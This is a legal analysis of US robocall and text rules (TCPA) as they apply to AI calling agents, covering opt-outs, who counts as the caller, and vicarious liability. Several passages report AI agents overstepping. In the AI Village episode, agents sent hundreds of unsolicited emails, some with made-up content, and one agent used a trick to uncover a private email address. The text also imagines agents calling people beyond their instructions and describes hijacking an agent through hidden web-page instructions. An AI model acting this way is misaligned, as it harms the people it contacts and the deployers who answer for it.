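On September 30, 2026, the FCC voted 3–0 to replace the suspended rule, with the changes to take effect on November 25. They were still on schedule the day before, according to *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026). *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (Wiley, 2026) describes the main changes.

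A caller may now treat an opt-out from an informational call or text as covering only that category of message, so someone can stop payment reminders and keep receiving fraud alerts. An opt-out from a sales call still ends consent to all of that caller's sales calls and texts.

A caller may also name one exclusive way to withdraw consent if it clearly discloses that method in the call or text. The method can be an automated voice or keypress option during the call, a reply using one of the standard words, or a website or phone number. The caller can then ignore requests made any other way. A caller that names no method must accept any reasonable one.

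Banks, utilities and consumer groups had all supported changes of this kind. According to the FCC's September draft, the American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62 percent of respondents worried that the all-or-nothing rule would cut off messages such as fraud alerts. The National Consumer Law Center accepted exclusive opt-out methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. It also wanted callers to offer a way to stop every type of message at once. The FCC is still deciding whether to require that, and whether to shorten the ten-day limit for honoring opt-outs.

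Wiley describes the exclusive method as part of a change to informational calls, but the permission it quotes covers any caller that names a method, so sellers may claim it too. Sellers would gain less from it, because if the woman tells the roofing company's agent not to call again, she has also made a do-not-call request, which the company must honor under separate rules.

Exclusive methods are open to legal challenge. *Insurance Marketing Coalition* held that the FCC can't make consent harder to give than it is at common law, and a plaintiff could argue that the FCC can't make consent harder to withdraw either. *Gager* supports that argument, because the Third Circuit based the right to withdraw on the common law and not on an FCC rule. The company would rely on the order and on the point that *ACA International* left open, although a notice at the end of a text is weak evidence of an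 agreement. Since *McLaughlin*, a trial judge doesn't have to follow the FCC on this question, so a company that ignores a plain request because it came in the wrong form is taking a risk.

### What changes when the agent understands the request

Companies defended exclusive opt-out methods mainly on cost, telling the FCC that their systems recognized standard words and that employees had to handle everything else by hand. Some judges had accepted a version of this argument before the 2024 rules. In *Viggiano v. Kohl's Department Stores* (2017), a customer answered the store's texts with sentences asking it to stop, and the system replied that it did not understand. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed her claim because the texts had told her to reply "STOP" and she had chosen to write something else. A federal judge in California dismissed a similar claim that year in *Epps v. Earth Fare*.

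Those decisions would be hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, which can interpret such a sentence without an employee's help. The transcript may show the agent answering, "Of course, I'll take you off our list." If the company then calls again, it can't plausibly say that the request was too unusual to process, and the woman can use the agent's reply to argue that the violation was knowing and seek triple damages.

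The 2026 order still lets a company making informational calls ignore a request to stop if the company has named another method for opting out. But a company that names the automated voice option may have unintentionally included its own AI agent. An agent that listens and answers is also an automated, interactive voice, although the FCC probably had in mind a menu that responds to spoken commands. Someone who tells the agent "stop calling" could argue that they used the method the company chose.

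An agent can understand a request to stop calling and still fail to act on it, because many agents start each call with no memory of the last one. The agent therefore needs a way to add the number to the company's do-not-call list. The texting agent and the calling agent have to share that list, because replying "STOP" to a sales text also ends consent to AI sales calls. The company must also act within a reasonable time, which may be shorter than the ten-day limit. If its software can block a number in seconds, it will have trouble justifying a call the following week.

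Some replies are unclear. "I'm busy" is not a withdrawal, and "I'm not interested" may refer only to the roof inspection. Under *Van Patten*, the person has to say clearly that she wants the calls to stop, but the company is liable if it misreads a withdrawal and keeps calling. The agent can ask once whether she wants the calls to stop, and the company should treat silence or a hang-up after that question as a yes.

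The agent has to stop selling once a consumer has opted out. The company may send one text confirming the request, which the FCC presumes lawful if it goes out within five minutes and contains no marketing. An agent instructed to win customers back might add a discount to that text. The company can avoid this by sending a prewritten confirmation instead of having the language model write one.

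## Work out who made the call

If the woman never agreed to the call, somebody has broken § 227(b), and her lawyer has to decide whom to sue. The obvious defendant is whoever made the call, who would be directly liable. A business can be vicariously liable for a call that someone else made as its legal agent.

Section 227(b) uses "make" for calls to mobile phones and "initiate" for calls to residential lines. The FCC uses "initiate" for both in its rules and gives the two verbs the same meaning. The verb matters less for do-not-call claims, which also cover calls made on a business's behalf.

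Ordinary usage helps a little in deciding who made a call. If someone asks her secretary to call the dentist, we say the secretary made the call, but if she tells her phone to call the dentist, we say she made it, although software did the dialing. An AI agent is also software, but it may decide whom to call, when, and what to say, as a secretary might.

### The FCC's ruling on Dish Network

Philip Charvat received thirty calls from telemarketers selling satellite television for EchoStar, which later became Dish Network. Twenty-seven of the calls used a recording. He sued EchoStar in 2007, and the company replied that independent contractors had made the calls. The federal government and four states sued Dish over similar calls in 2009. Courts in both cases referred to the FCC the question of who was responsible.

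The states pointed to a dictionary that defines "initiate" as causing something to begin. They argued that Dish caused the calls because it paid its retailers to find customers. Dish answered that the Act covers only the business or call center that places the unlawful calls.

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013) held that a person initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call", and that a minor role in the chain of events is generally not enough. The FCC rejected the states' reading because it would cover anybody without whom the call would not have happened. Under that reading, a manufacturer would initiate calls by every shop that resold its products. The agency had also long defined a "telemarketer" as whoever initiates a sales call and a "seller" as the business on whose behalf the call is made. That distinction would be lost if sellers always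 initiated their contractors' calls, because every seller would then be a telemarketer too.

Under an FCC exception, a seller can be directly liable for a call that another company dials if the seller is deeply involved in placing that specific call. The FCC's example was a seller that gives the contractor "specific and comprehensive instructions as to timing and the manner of the call".

Since *McLaughlin*, a trial judge may read "make" and "initiate" differently from the FCC. But the FCC's reading has a good chance of lasting, because Congress wrote "on behalf of" into the do-not-call provision and left it out of § 227(b). That omission suggests that a party must do more than benefit from a call to "make" it under § 227(b).

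### The 2015 test and three apps

By 2015 the FCC had to apply this definition to phone apps that sent texts for their users. In its *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015), the agency told courts to look at all the circumstances and decide who took the steps necessary to physically place the call. Courts should also ask whether anyone else was so involved that, given the purposes of the Act, the law should treat that person as having initiated it, so a call can have more than one maker. The D.C. Circuit later set aside the order's definition of an autodialer but left this part alone.

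YouMail's app could send an automatic text to anyone who left its user a voicemail. The user decided whether to send these replies, which categories of caller should get them and whether to add a message. The software then sent each text without asking again. The FCC ruled that the user initiated the texts, and that YouMail did not become their maker by adding a link to its own website. It emphasized that the service only responded to people who had just called the user.

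A man who received a text from Glide's video messaging app said that, until July 2013, the app had automatically texted invitations to everyone in a new user's address book unless the user opted out. Glide said that its users chose whether to send the invitations, and to whom. The FCC did not resolve the dispute, but it ruled that Glide was the maker of the texts if the app sent them to every contact with little or no control by the user.

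To invite friends to TextMe, a calling and texting app, a user had to tap "invite your friends", choose all or some of them, and tap again to send. TextMe wrote and sent the invitation, which advertised its own app. The FCC was concerned that the company controlled the content, but ruled that the user was the maker of the call because the user's choices "effectively program the cloud-based dialer".

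The TextMe ruling is the hardest to defend because the company wrote and sent an advertisement for itself, which looks a lot like physically placing the call. But the three results are consistent if what matters is who decided that a particular person, or a defined group, should get a message. The user decided that in YouMail and TextMe, and the company decided it in Glide. This reading also fits the Act's concern with privacy, since the recipient objects that somebody chose to disturb them.

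The order also covered collect calls, which the recipient pays for. The service that connects a collect call may first play the recipient a recorded message, but the FCC ruled that the maker of the call is the person who supplies the number and controls the content. An AI assistant does much the same thing as that service when it calls a number its user chose, announces the user and connects them. The comparison no longer holds if the assistant conducts the whole conversation, because the user doesn't control what the recipient hears.

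### Lawsuits over invitation texts

Kevin Sterk sued Path, a social network whose software uploaded new users' phone contacts, after he received one of its promotional texts. Path argued that its system was not an autodialer because users supplied human intervention when they clicked through prompts to share their contacts. In *Sterk v. Path, Inc*, Der-Yeghiayan (2014) found that those clicks only helped Path collect numbers. He ruled only on the autodialer question, not on who had made the calls, and his ruling would fail under *Duguid*. His point about the clicks is still useful, because giving an AI agent access to an address book is not the same as choosing to contact everyone in it.

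Most of the later cases favored the apps. In December 2013, McKenna received a text about Whisper, an app for sharing secrets, that read, "Someone you know has anonymously invited you to join Whisper". In *McKenna v. WhisperText, LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claim because the app could send invitations only at a user's direction and only to people the user had selected. The same court relied on human choice again that year in a case about the shopping app Shopkick.

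The facts of *Cour v. Life360* are closer to contact made by an AI agent because software helped pick the recipients. Life360 makes an app that shows people where their family and friends are. When a new user agreed to share contacts, an algorithm recommended some of them and checked their names. The user could uncheck any or all of them before pressing "Invite". Terry Cour, who had never used the app, received a text reading "TJ, check this out!" with a link.

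Henderson (2016), in *Cour v. Life360, Inc*, held that the user had made the call. The algorithm's recommendations did not matter, he reasoned, because invitations went out only after the user pressed the button, and only to contacts still on the list. Cour also objected that Life360 never told users that the invitations would be texts. Henderson thought this made no difference, because whoever chooses to send an unwanted invitation is responsible for the invasion of privacy, even without knowing how it will arrive.

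A federal judge in Illinois reached the opposite result a few months later in *Warciak v. One*, which the law firm Severson quotes. The After School app asked new users to prove that they were students by picking out classmates from their contacts. It then texted those classmates, although the screen was labeled "Student Verification" and never used the word "invite". Judge Kennelly let the claim against the company go forward because it didn't matter that users had selected the recipients if they didn't know that anyone would receive a message.

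The two decisions are compatible. Life360's users knew they were contacting people but didn't know how, while After School's users did not know they were contacting anyone. Choosing a recipient can count as making the call only if the user understands that a message will go out.

In *Wright v. Lyft*, a federal judge in Washington state likewise treated Lyft's users as the makers of its invitation texts. The same litigation led to the state supreme court's 2017 ruling on Washington's own statute. A company can avoid direct liability under the federal Act and still face a claim under a state law that covers those who assist in sending texts.

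### When the customer supplies the numbers, the message and the time

Dyck-O'Neal, a debt collector, hired VoApps to put recorded messages in people's voicemail. Karen Saunders received one and sued in 2017. Each day that it wanted messages sent, Dyck-O'Neal uploaded a campaign with the phone numbers, the day and time, the caller ID and the recording. VoApps sent the messages, under a contract that described it as a "passive conduit".

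In *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal, Inc* (2025), Dyck-O'Neal argued that it could not be directly liable because VoApps had sent the messages and its own role was clerical. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan disagreed. Judge Jonker quoted the FCC's 2013 exception, under which a seller can be directly liable if it gives specific and comprehensive instructions, and wrote that this was "the precise situation here". He also held that the company could be liable under agency law even if it had not made the calls itself. He left open whether Saunders had consented.

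TCPAWorld's *NOT MINIMAL*, written by a lawyer who usually sides with defendants, describes the company's motion as close to frivolous. It describes a standing conflict between callers, who want the platform to count as the maker of the call, and platforms, which want to count as conduits. It advises callers who want the platform to be the maker to put real trust in it and say so clearly in the contract. Giving the platform a list of numbers with explicit instructions will defeat that argument.

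Jonker decided the case four months before *McLaughlin*, but his result doesn't depend on deference to the FCC. A company that chooses whom to call, when to call and what to play has made the call in any ordinary sense.

### Why an agent's choices belong to somebody

A deployer's argument that nobody made a call because an AI agent chose the recipient unprompted would have failed in 1991. The autodialers that worried Congress called numbers that no person had chosen or even seen, and the telemarketer running the machine was plainly the caller. A language model chooses better than a random number generator, but its owner knows just as little about who will be called. A recipient also doesn't have to prove intent, because the caller's state of mind matters only for triple damages.

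If the roofing company runs its own agent, it is both user and deployer. The manager's instructions and the agent's choices both belong to the company, so the company made the call no matter how much it left to the agent. The distinction between user and deployer matters when a software company runs the agent as a service and the roofer subscribes to it. Which of them made the call then depends partly on how much each decided, and the answer probably differs between three designs.

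### The user approves each recipient

Suppose the software company's agent finds forty homeowners and shows their names to the roofer's sales manager, who ticks the ones to call. Under the reasoning in the TextMe ruling and *Cour*, the roofer made the calls, even if the agent suggested the names or ticked some of them in advance, provided the manager could remove them.

The manager's approval has to be informed. A button marked "Call these people now" is enough, but one marked "Verify leads" creates the problem in *Warciak*. Approving two hundred names with a single click probably counts, because a TextMe user could invite every friend at once. But a court might hesitate to extend the TextMe ruling to a manager who has never heard of these homeowners, since people recognize the names in their own address books.

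The agent also writes its side of each conversation, and the manager can't review that beforehand. TextMe wrote its invitations without becoming the maker, but each was a single message with wording the company had already set. An agent may talk for ten minutes and say something different to each person. If it also promotes the software company's own products, the software company begins to resemble Glide.

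Approving the call makes the roofer a maker of it, but doesn't necessarily clear the software company, which physically placed it. In Jonker, the court held the customer liable but did not rule out liability for VoApps.

The same reasoning applies to private individuals. Someone who tells a consumer assistant to phone a particular plumber has probably made that call, and would owe the damages if the plumber had not consented. TextMe's users faced little practical risk, especially after *Duguid* narrowed the definition of an autodialer. A user whose assistant speaks in an artificial voice faces more risk, because the voice alone brings the call under § 227(b).

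### The user sets a goal and the agent picks the recipients

Now suppose the manager types "book twenty roof inspections this month" and leaves the rest to the agent, which searches property records, chooses which homeowners to call and when, and writes what it will say.

The software company is more likely than the roofer to count as the caller here. It placed the calls, and its system chose the recipients, as Glide's did in the version of events on which the FCC ruled against Glide. The roofer gave none of the instructions that made Dyck-O'Neal liable. Its position is closer to Dish's, since it pays another company for customers and leaves the calling to that company. The FCC held that a company does not initiate calls by paying for them in this way.

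The roofer's defense is weaker than Dish's in one respect. Dish hired independent businesses with their own staff, while the roofer is using a program, and people who operate a machine are usually responsible for what it does. A plaintiff could argue that typing a goal counts as programming the dialer, a phrase the FCC used in its TextMe ruling. The roofer also knows that the agent will call strangers, which Glide's users may not have known.

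This argument gets stronger as the manager's instructions get more specific. An instruction like "Call every homeowner in this ZIP code whose roof is over twenty years old, between five and seven in the evening" leaves the agent little to decide. No person has approved the individual names, but the YouMail ruling shows that choosing a category can be enough. A plaintiff would have to concede that YouMail's categories contained only people who had just called the user. That difference is substantial when the agent makes sales calls to strangers, but it helps a business whose agent only texts people back after missed calls. The business is the maker of those replies because it set them up, and the software company can use the same defense YouMail did.

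If direct liability were the only kind, a customer could therefore lower its risk of liability by giving vague instructions, since a roofer that leaves everything to the agent is less likely to count as the maker of the call. Vicarious liability removes some of that advantage, because a court can still hold the roofer responsible for calls made on its behalf.

A software company's risk of liability grows as its agent becomes more independent. A calling platform that follows a customer's list can argue that it is only a conduit for the customer's calls. That argument is harder to make for a company that advertises an agent able to find prospects and call them without supervision, because a plaintiff can quote the advertisement as evidence that the company decided whom to call.

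### The agent contacts people nobody asked it to

An agent may also go beyond its task. The manager might tell it to phone twelve people who had asked for quotes, and the agent might also call their neighbors on the assumption that they need roofs too. The manager did not choose the neighbors or know that they would get calls, so under *Warciak* and the Glide ruling, the manager is not the maker of those calls. The deployer probably is, because its system took every step needed to place them.

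If the user installed the agent on their own computer, there may be no separate deployer, and the programmers who published the software never handled the call. Someone who downloads a free agent, connects it to a calling platform and leaves it running overnight has taken on Glide's role without Glide's resources to pay a judgment.

A stranger might also take control of the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. Under the FCC's 2015 test, the stranger could count as the initiator, because a person who plants instructions to call certain numbers is deeply involved in those calls. The deployer would still have taken the steps to physically place the calls, and no court appears to have decided whether it could escape liability by proving that someone had interfered with the agent.

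The best-documented case of agents contacting strangers involves email. In its AI Village experiment, the nonprofit Sage gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and publishes what they do. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that on December 22, 2025, the project told ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. Over the next few days, they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers, teachers and others.

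One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and who responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's logs. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address with a trick that reveals the email address behind a change to public code. It typed the message over several sessions, sent it on Christmas Day and checked the sent folder to confirm that it had gone. It then recorded the act as complete and began looking for its next recipient.

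According to the logs and the project's instructions, nobody told the agents to email Pike, or to use email at all. But the project did ask for kindness towards "a variety of different humans", and it counted an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents could hardly meet that condition without contacting people. So although the episode is often described as agents acting on their own, it is closer to a case where a user sets a goal than to one where an agent abandons its task.

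The project also had some warning. Willison quotes its earlier account of how four of its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of them containing errors or made-up information. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, told Willison that the project should probably have changed the agents' instructions then. On December 26, it instructed them not to send unsolicited emails.

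The order of the complaints is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's summary of the week, which comes with a warning about possible inaccuracies. The summary seems to place a reply of "Stop" from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, before the email he was answering.

If the agents had phoned those people's mobiles in an artificial voice instead of emailing them, Sage would almost certainly have been the maker of the calls. It ran the agents, provided the accounts and set the goal, so no user or customer could share the blame. The calls would have been unlawful without consent even though they weren't sales calls. A plaintiff could also have used the earlier emails to argue that Sage knew what its agents were likely to do, to support a request to the judge for triple damages.

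Willison at first thought the project should have cut off the agents' email accounts instead of instructing them. He then realized that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could sign up for a free account elsewhere. An agent that makes phone calls is easier to restrict because it usually needs a paid account with a calling platform. A deployer that gives an agent both a browser and a payment card loses much of that protection.

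Some people blamed Anthropic because the email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", but Willison pointed out that the company did not run the experiment. Anthropic supplied the model, and under the FCC's test, supplying a model that another organization uses to write and send messages is very different from physically placing a call.

### How email law and UK law define the same act

The FCC might have read "initiate" more broadly if Congress had defined the word for calls as it did for email. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a person initiates a message by originating it, transmitting it or procuring someone else to do either. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing another person to initiate the message on one's behalf. The Act also allows a message to have more than one initiator.

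This is close to the reading that the states urged on the FCC in their dispute with Dish. A roofer that pays a software company to have its agent email homeowners has procured the emails, so both businesses have initiated them. A roofer that prompts its own agent has not procured the emails, because the definition refers to inducing another *person*, but it has still initiated them by originating them itself. The definition also requires intent, so a customer whose supplier's agent emails people outside its instructions can argue that it never intended those messages.

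In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the definition to emails. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts and offered $100 to users who recruited enough friends. When a user clicked to take part, Power's software caused messages to go out through Facebook, which in some cases emailed the friends. The court held that the users, Power and Facebook had all initiated the emails. On similar facts involving texts, the FCC had treated TextMe's user as the only maker.

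CAN-SPAM excludes "routine conveyance", which is the automatic carrying, storing or other handling of an email when another person has identified the recipients or supplied their addresses. An email service that sends to its customer's list can rely on this exclusion, but a service whose agent decides whom to email cannot easily do so, because no other person identified the recipients.

Email law defines an initiator broadly but imposes weaker duties. A business may send a commercial email without consent if it is honest about the sender and subject, gives a postal address and honors requests to stop. Ordinary recipients can't sue, so enforcement falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission, the states and internet access providers.

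The United Kingdom's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 forbid a person to transmit, or instigate the transmission of, unsolicited marketing emails or texts to individuals without their prior consent, subject to an exception for existing customers. The rules on automated marketing calls also cover both transmitting and instigating. The regulations don't define "instigate", but the High Court considered it in *Microsoft v. McDonald* (2006), a case about a man who sold lists of email addresses to spammers. The judge thought that instigating a message takes positive encouragement, not just making the message possible.

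The UK regulator has treated companies as instigators even when they didn't send the messages themselves. In 2021 it fined two companies in the Saga group, which sells insurance and other services to older people, a total of £225,000 for instigating more than 157 million emails that partner firms and their affiliates had sent. Under this rule, a roofer that types "book twenty inspections" and knows that the agent will email strangers has probably instigated the emails, even though it chose none of the recipients. The model provider has a good defense, because supplying a general-purpose model makes the emails possible without encouraging anybody to send them.

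Neither law would have helped Pike much. CAN-SPAM applies to email whose primary purpose is commercial, and the message he received advertised no product. The UK rule covers only direct marketing. The regulator counts a charity promoting its aims as direct marketing, but it is doubtful that a thank-you note that mentions the project in its signature would qualify. If he had received the same thanks in an artificial-voice call to his mobile, he would have had a claim for $500 under § 227(b).

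## Work out when a business answers for calls others make

A roofer that gives a software company's AI agent a goal and leaves the rest to it may not have made the resulting calls, but it can still be liable for them if the software company was acting as its legal agent. Section 227(b) doesn't mention this kind of liability. The FCC concluded in its 2013 Dish Network ruling, however, that the section includes the ordinary law of agency, the rules on when one person is liable for what another does on their behalf. Courts usually read those rules into federal statutes that let people sue for a wrong.

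The FCC thought that people would often have no remedy unless sellers could be liable for their telemarketers' calls. Telemarketers may be abroad, have no money or hide who they are, and a seller may use thousands of them, so suing a few would change little. Dish objected that sellers would face unpredictable and unlimited liability. The FCC answered that they could choose reputable telemarketers, monitor them and require them by contract to cover any losses. The Supreme Court accepted in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that agency law applies, and trial courts cite that decision for the point, including the District of Arizona in *Soale v. eXp Realty LLC*. *McLaughlin* is therefore unlikely to change the rule.

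### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The FCC recognized three grounds for holding a seller liable for a telemarketer's calls. One is actual authority, which requires that the seller wanted the telemarketer to act on its behalf and under its control, and that the telemarketer agreed. The seller is then liable for calls that it told the telemarketer to make or that fit its general instructions.

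Under apparent authority, a seller is liable if somebody reasonably believed that the telemarketer represented it, and that belief came from something the seller did. A stranger who merely says he works for the roofer has no apparent authority, because the roofer did nothing to support the claim. The FCC said that evidence of apparent authority could include the seller letting the telemarketer see customer records or detailed prices, enter orders in its sales system, or use its trade name, or the seller writing or approving the scripts. In the FCC's view, a seller is also responsible if it should have known that a telemarketer it had authorized was breaking the law and it took no effective steps to stop that. A contract clause forbidding unlawful calls doesn't by itself protect the seller, because limits that only the two businesses know about don't restrict apparent authority.

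A seller ratifies a call after the fact by knowingly accepting its benefits, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if the seller agrees to be bound by it. For example, a seller may ratify unlawful calls by continuing to use a telemarketer after learning that it keeps making them.

The FCC refused to make sellers answer for every call that benefited them. Commissioner Pai, who dissented in part, wanted a broader rule for do-not-call claims because Congress wrote "on behalf of" into § 227(c). He described a person who gets one call from each of two telemarketers selling for the same company. If only one of them is the company's legal agent, only one call counts, and she can't sue under § 227(c), which requires more than one. The FCC conceded that Congress's words might support a broader rule, but said it would have to adopt one through a formal rulemaking. Since *McLaughlin*, a trial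 judge could adopt Pai's reading without waiting for the agency.

Dish also challenged the FCC's examples of apparent authority, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in January 2014 because the examples were only guidance, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA Cases is Not Binding on Courts*. Judges could therefore depart from them long before *McLaughlin*.

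### Dish and the warnings it ignored

In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio rejected Philip Charvat's claims against EchoStar, as Dish was then called, because its retailers alone decided how to sell and whom to call. EchoStar set the prices and could dismiss a retailer for breaking telemarketing law, but the judge didn't think that gave it enough control.

Thomas Krakauer's case against Dish ended differently. In May 2009 he began receiving calls from Satellite Systems Network, which sold only Dish's services at the time. His number had been on the National Do Not Call Registry since 2003. He complained to Dish and later sued it on behalf of everyone the firm had called in the same way. A jury found that the firm had acted as Dish's agent, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Krakauer v. Dish Network* (2019).

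Judge Wilkinson found plenty of evidence that Dish controlled the firm. The contract gave Dish broad authority over the firm's business, including what technology the firm used and what records it kept, and the firm used Dish's name and logo. Dish had also described its power over the firm's compliance with telemarketing law in an agreement with 46 state attorneys general. Several witnesses testified that Dish knew about the unlawful calls, did nothing meaningful to stop them and profited from them. The jury could infer from this that Dish had accepted the calls as part of the firm's job.

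Dish pointed out that its contract described the firm as an independent contractor. Wilkinson replied that the label didn't settle the matter, because agency law protects outsiders, who get no benefit from a disclaimer two companies sign with each other. He added that parties who want the benefits of an independent contractor relationship "have to actually have one". Dish had also occasionally told the firm to follow the law, but the trial judge considered those instructions "empty words".

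The trial judge tripled the jury's award, bringing the judgment to $61,243,800 for 18,066 people. She found the violations willful for two independent reasons. A principal takes on its agent's willfulness, and Dish itself had been indifferent to what was happening. She rejected Dish's claim of ignorance because its agent had made tens of thousands of unlawful calls in little more than a year, and even a cursory check would have revealed them.

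### Why Royal was not liable

Royal Administration Services sold vehicle service contracts, often called extended warranties, through about twenty marketing firms. One of them, All American Auto Protection, called Charles Jones and Josh Watson on mobile numbers listed in the do-not-call registry. In *Jones v. Royal Administration Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that Royal was not liable for those calls.

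The plaintiffs argued that All American had actual authority to make the calls. But Royal's contract expressly forbade any act that broke state or federal law, "including but not limited to 'robo-calling'", and the plaintiffs had no evidence that Royal had ever told All American anything else.

They also argued that Royal controlled the "manner and means" of the work so closely that it should be liable for the telemarketers' actions, as an employer is for its employees' actions. The court adopted ten factors for deciding this, including how much control the business exercises, whether the caller has a distinct occupation, who supplies the equipment and workplace, how long the arrangement lasts, and whether the business pays by time or by the job.

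Royal had some control over All American. It approved the scripts, received weekly sales reports, trained the staff and once suspended All American on suspicion of breaking its standards. Royal's president visited the call center about a dozen times. But Royal couldn't set the telemarketers' hours or tell them how many calls to make. All American used its own phones and premises, sold for many companies and earned a commission on each sale. Its telemarketers sold the general idea of a service contract before choosing whose to offer. The only plan they offered either plaintiff was one that Royal didn't sell through them.

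*Krakauer* and *Jones* can be reconciled by how each company followed up after telling its telemarketers to obey the law. Royal asked whether its telemarketing firm was checking the registry, received assurances that it was, and acted at least once on its suspicions. Dish had evidence that its instructions weren't working and didn't change them. *Jones* is also narrow, because the plaintiffs didn't argue apparent authority or ratification on appeal and the court expressly declined to rule on either.

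### Ratification and willful ignorance

Flemming Kristensen received a text in December 2011 offering him a loan of up to $5,000. AC Referral had bought lists of phone numbers and sent the texts. It was one of thousands of "publishers" that Click Media paid to find borrowers. Click Media sold the leads to LeadPile, which sold them to three payday lenders.

In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can ratify an act only if the person who did it was its agent or claimed to be. AC Referral sent texts meant to bring customers to the lenders and LeadPile, but it had never heard of them before the lawsuit, so they could not have ratified the texts.

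AC Referral was Click Media's agent, so the case against Click Media depended on what it knew. A company normally ratifies only what it knows about, but it can't ignore facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. Kristensen argued that the contract should have prompted Click Media to investigate, because it allowed text marketing and required AC Referral to follow the TCPA. The court disagreed because texting was a common way to advertise and didn't suggest anything unlawful. Click Media contacted AC Referral about suspicious texts only after the period the lawsuit covered.

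A year later, the same court found such a warning in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). The loan servicer for USA Funds had hired debt collectors, and Henderson accused the collectors of making unlawful calls. According to Delnero, USA Funds discovered the alleged violations in audits and still accepted the money the collectors brought in. The court held that a creditor does not automatically answer for its debt collectors. But a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls through actual knowledge or willful ignorance, according to a case summary by the law firm Reed Smith (2019).

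Judge Bybee dissented, predicting that the decision would "send shudders through the industry", according to Manatt's *Possibility of Vicarious Liability for Lenders in Ninth Circuit*. He didn't think Congress had asked judges to cause that much disruption. Avoiding audits would be a mistake for any company whose vendor calls on a large scale, since the trial judge in *Krakauer* treated Dish's failure to look as willful ignorance. *Henderson* might still lead creditors to think it is safer not to audit, because USA Funds got its knowledge from an audit.

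Refunding a customer can defeat a claim that the seller ratified the telemarketer's calls. In *Aguilar v. Liberty Bankers Life Insurance Co.*, decided in July 2026, a man bought a life insurance policy from a telemarketer to prove which insurer was behind the calls. The insurer refunded him, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed his claim on all three grounds, as TCPAWorld's *Refunded and Dismissed* (2026) reports. A refund to the one customer who complains should count for less if the seller keeps its other sales from the same campaign.

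### Chains of contractors, and what a plaintiff must allege

A company can be liable as a principal even if it is neither the seller nor the caller. In *Gomez*, the US Navy hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald for a recruiting campaign, and the agency had a subcontractor send the texts. Jose Gomez received one and sued the agency, and the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead in 2014. Under the court's rule, as the law firm Wilson Turner Kosmo quotes it, a defendant can be liable if the plaintiff establishes an agency relationship between the defendant and "a third-party caller". A marketing company that hires another company's AI calling service for a client is in Campbell-Ewald's position.

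*Bilek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2021) involved a longer chain of companies. Jenner & Block's *The Ninth and Seventh Circuits Revive Robocall Suits Under the TCPA* describes how Federal, a health insurer, had contracted with Health Insurance Innovations to sell its policies, and how Bilek blamed both companies for robocalls about those policies. Lead generators had placed the calls. According to the National Law Review, Bilek alleged that Federal had approved the scripts and allowed the use of its trade name and proprietary information, and that Health Insurance Innovations had given the lead generators their scripts and emailed quotes to the people they reached. These allegations resemble the FCC's list of evidence for apparent authority. The trial judge dismissed the case because Bilek hadn't alleged control over the calls themselves, but the Seventh Circuit reversed.

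According to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Moves Vicarious Liability Claims Forward*, the Seventh Circuit also attributed the lead generators' calls into Illinois to Health Insurance Innovations when it decided whether Illinois courts had jurisdiction over the company. A business that hires someone to call nationwide may therefore have to defend itself in any state where people received those calls.

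The lenders in *Kristensen* were also several contracts away from the sender, but the text message didn't identify them and they had supplied no script. Federal's name and sales material, by contrast, had allegedly reached the callers through the chain of contracts. The number of contracts between a seller and the callers doesn't protect the seller if it passed its own name down to them.

Plaintiffs often can't allege this much, because a recipient hears only the call. Ortega, who represented himself, received several calls about solar products in April 2025, although he had been on the registry since 2012 and had repeatedly asked the caller to stop. When he pretended to be interested to find out who was calling, the telemarketer gave a fictitious business name and a website that didn't exist. The next day, a man who said he was from the solar company Powur called and said the earlier calls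 had come from its "marketing team". In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed Ortega's case because he hadn't plausibly alleged that the telemarketers were Powur's agents (Faegre Drinker, *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage*, 2026). In May a federal judge in Washington state dismissed claims against two insurers for a similar reason (Faegre Drinker, *Washington Federal Court Dismisses TCPA Claims, Finding Insufficient Allegations of Vicarious Liability*, 2026).

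The result in *Ortega* seems harsh, because without a court order a recipient can't get much more evidence than a follow-up call from someone who claims to work for the seller and to know where the first calls came from. The FCC stressed in 2013 that people need only make a reasonable allegation when they file, and can get the contracts and scripts from the seller later. But the FCC's view doesn't bind a trial judge, so a plaintiff should collect whatever connects the call to the seller's own systems, such as an emailed quote, a price that only the seller would know or an entry on the seller's calendar.

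### Whether an AI agent can be a legal agent

In all of these cases, one business had hired another. An AI agent also acts for somebody and may exceed its instructions, but it is not a legal agent under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Courts deciding TCPA cases take their agency law largely from this 2006 summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. According to its comments, a legal agent must be a person, meaning somebody who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, so a company qualifies but a computer program does not. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways that neither their designers nor their users expected.

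The federal law on electronic signatures uses the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step, but it doesn't make the software responsible for anything.

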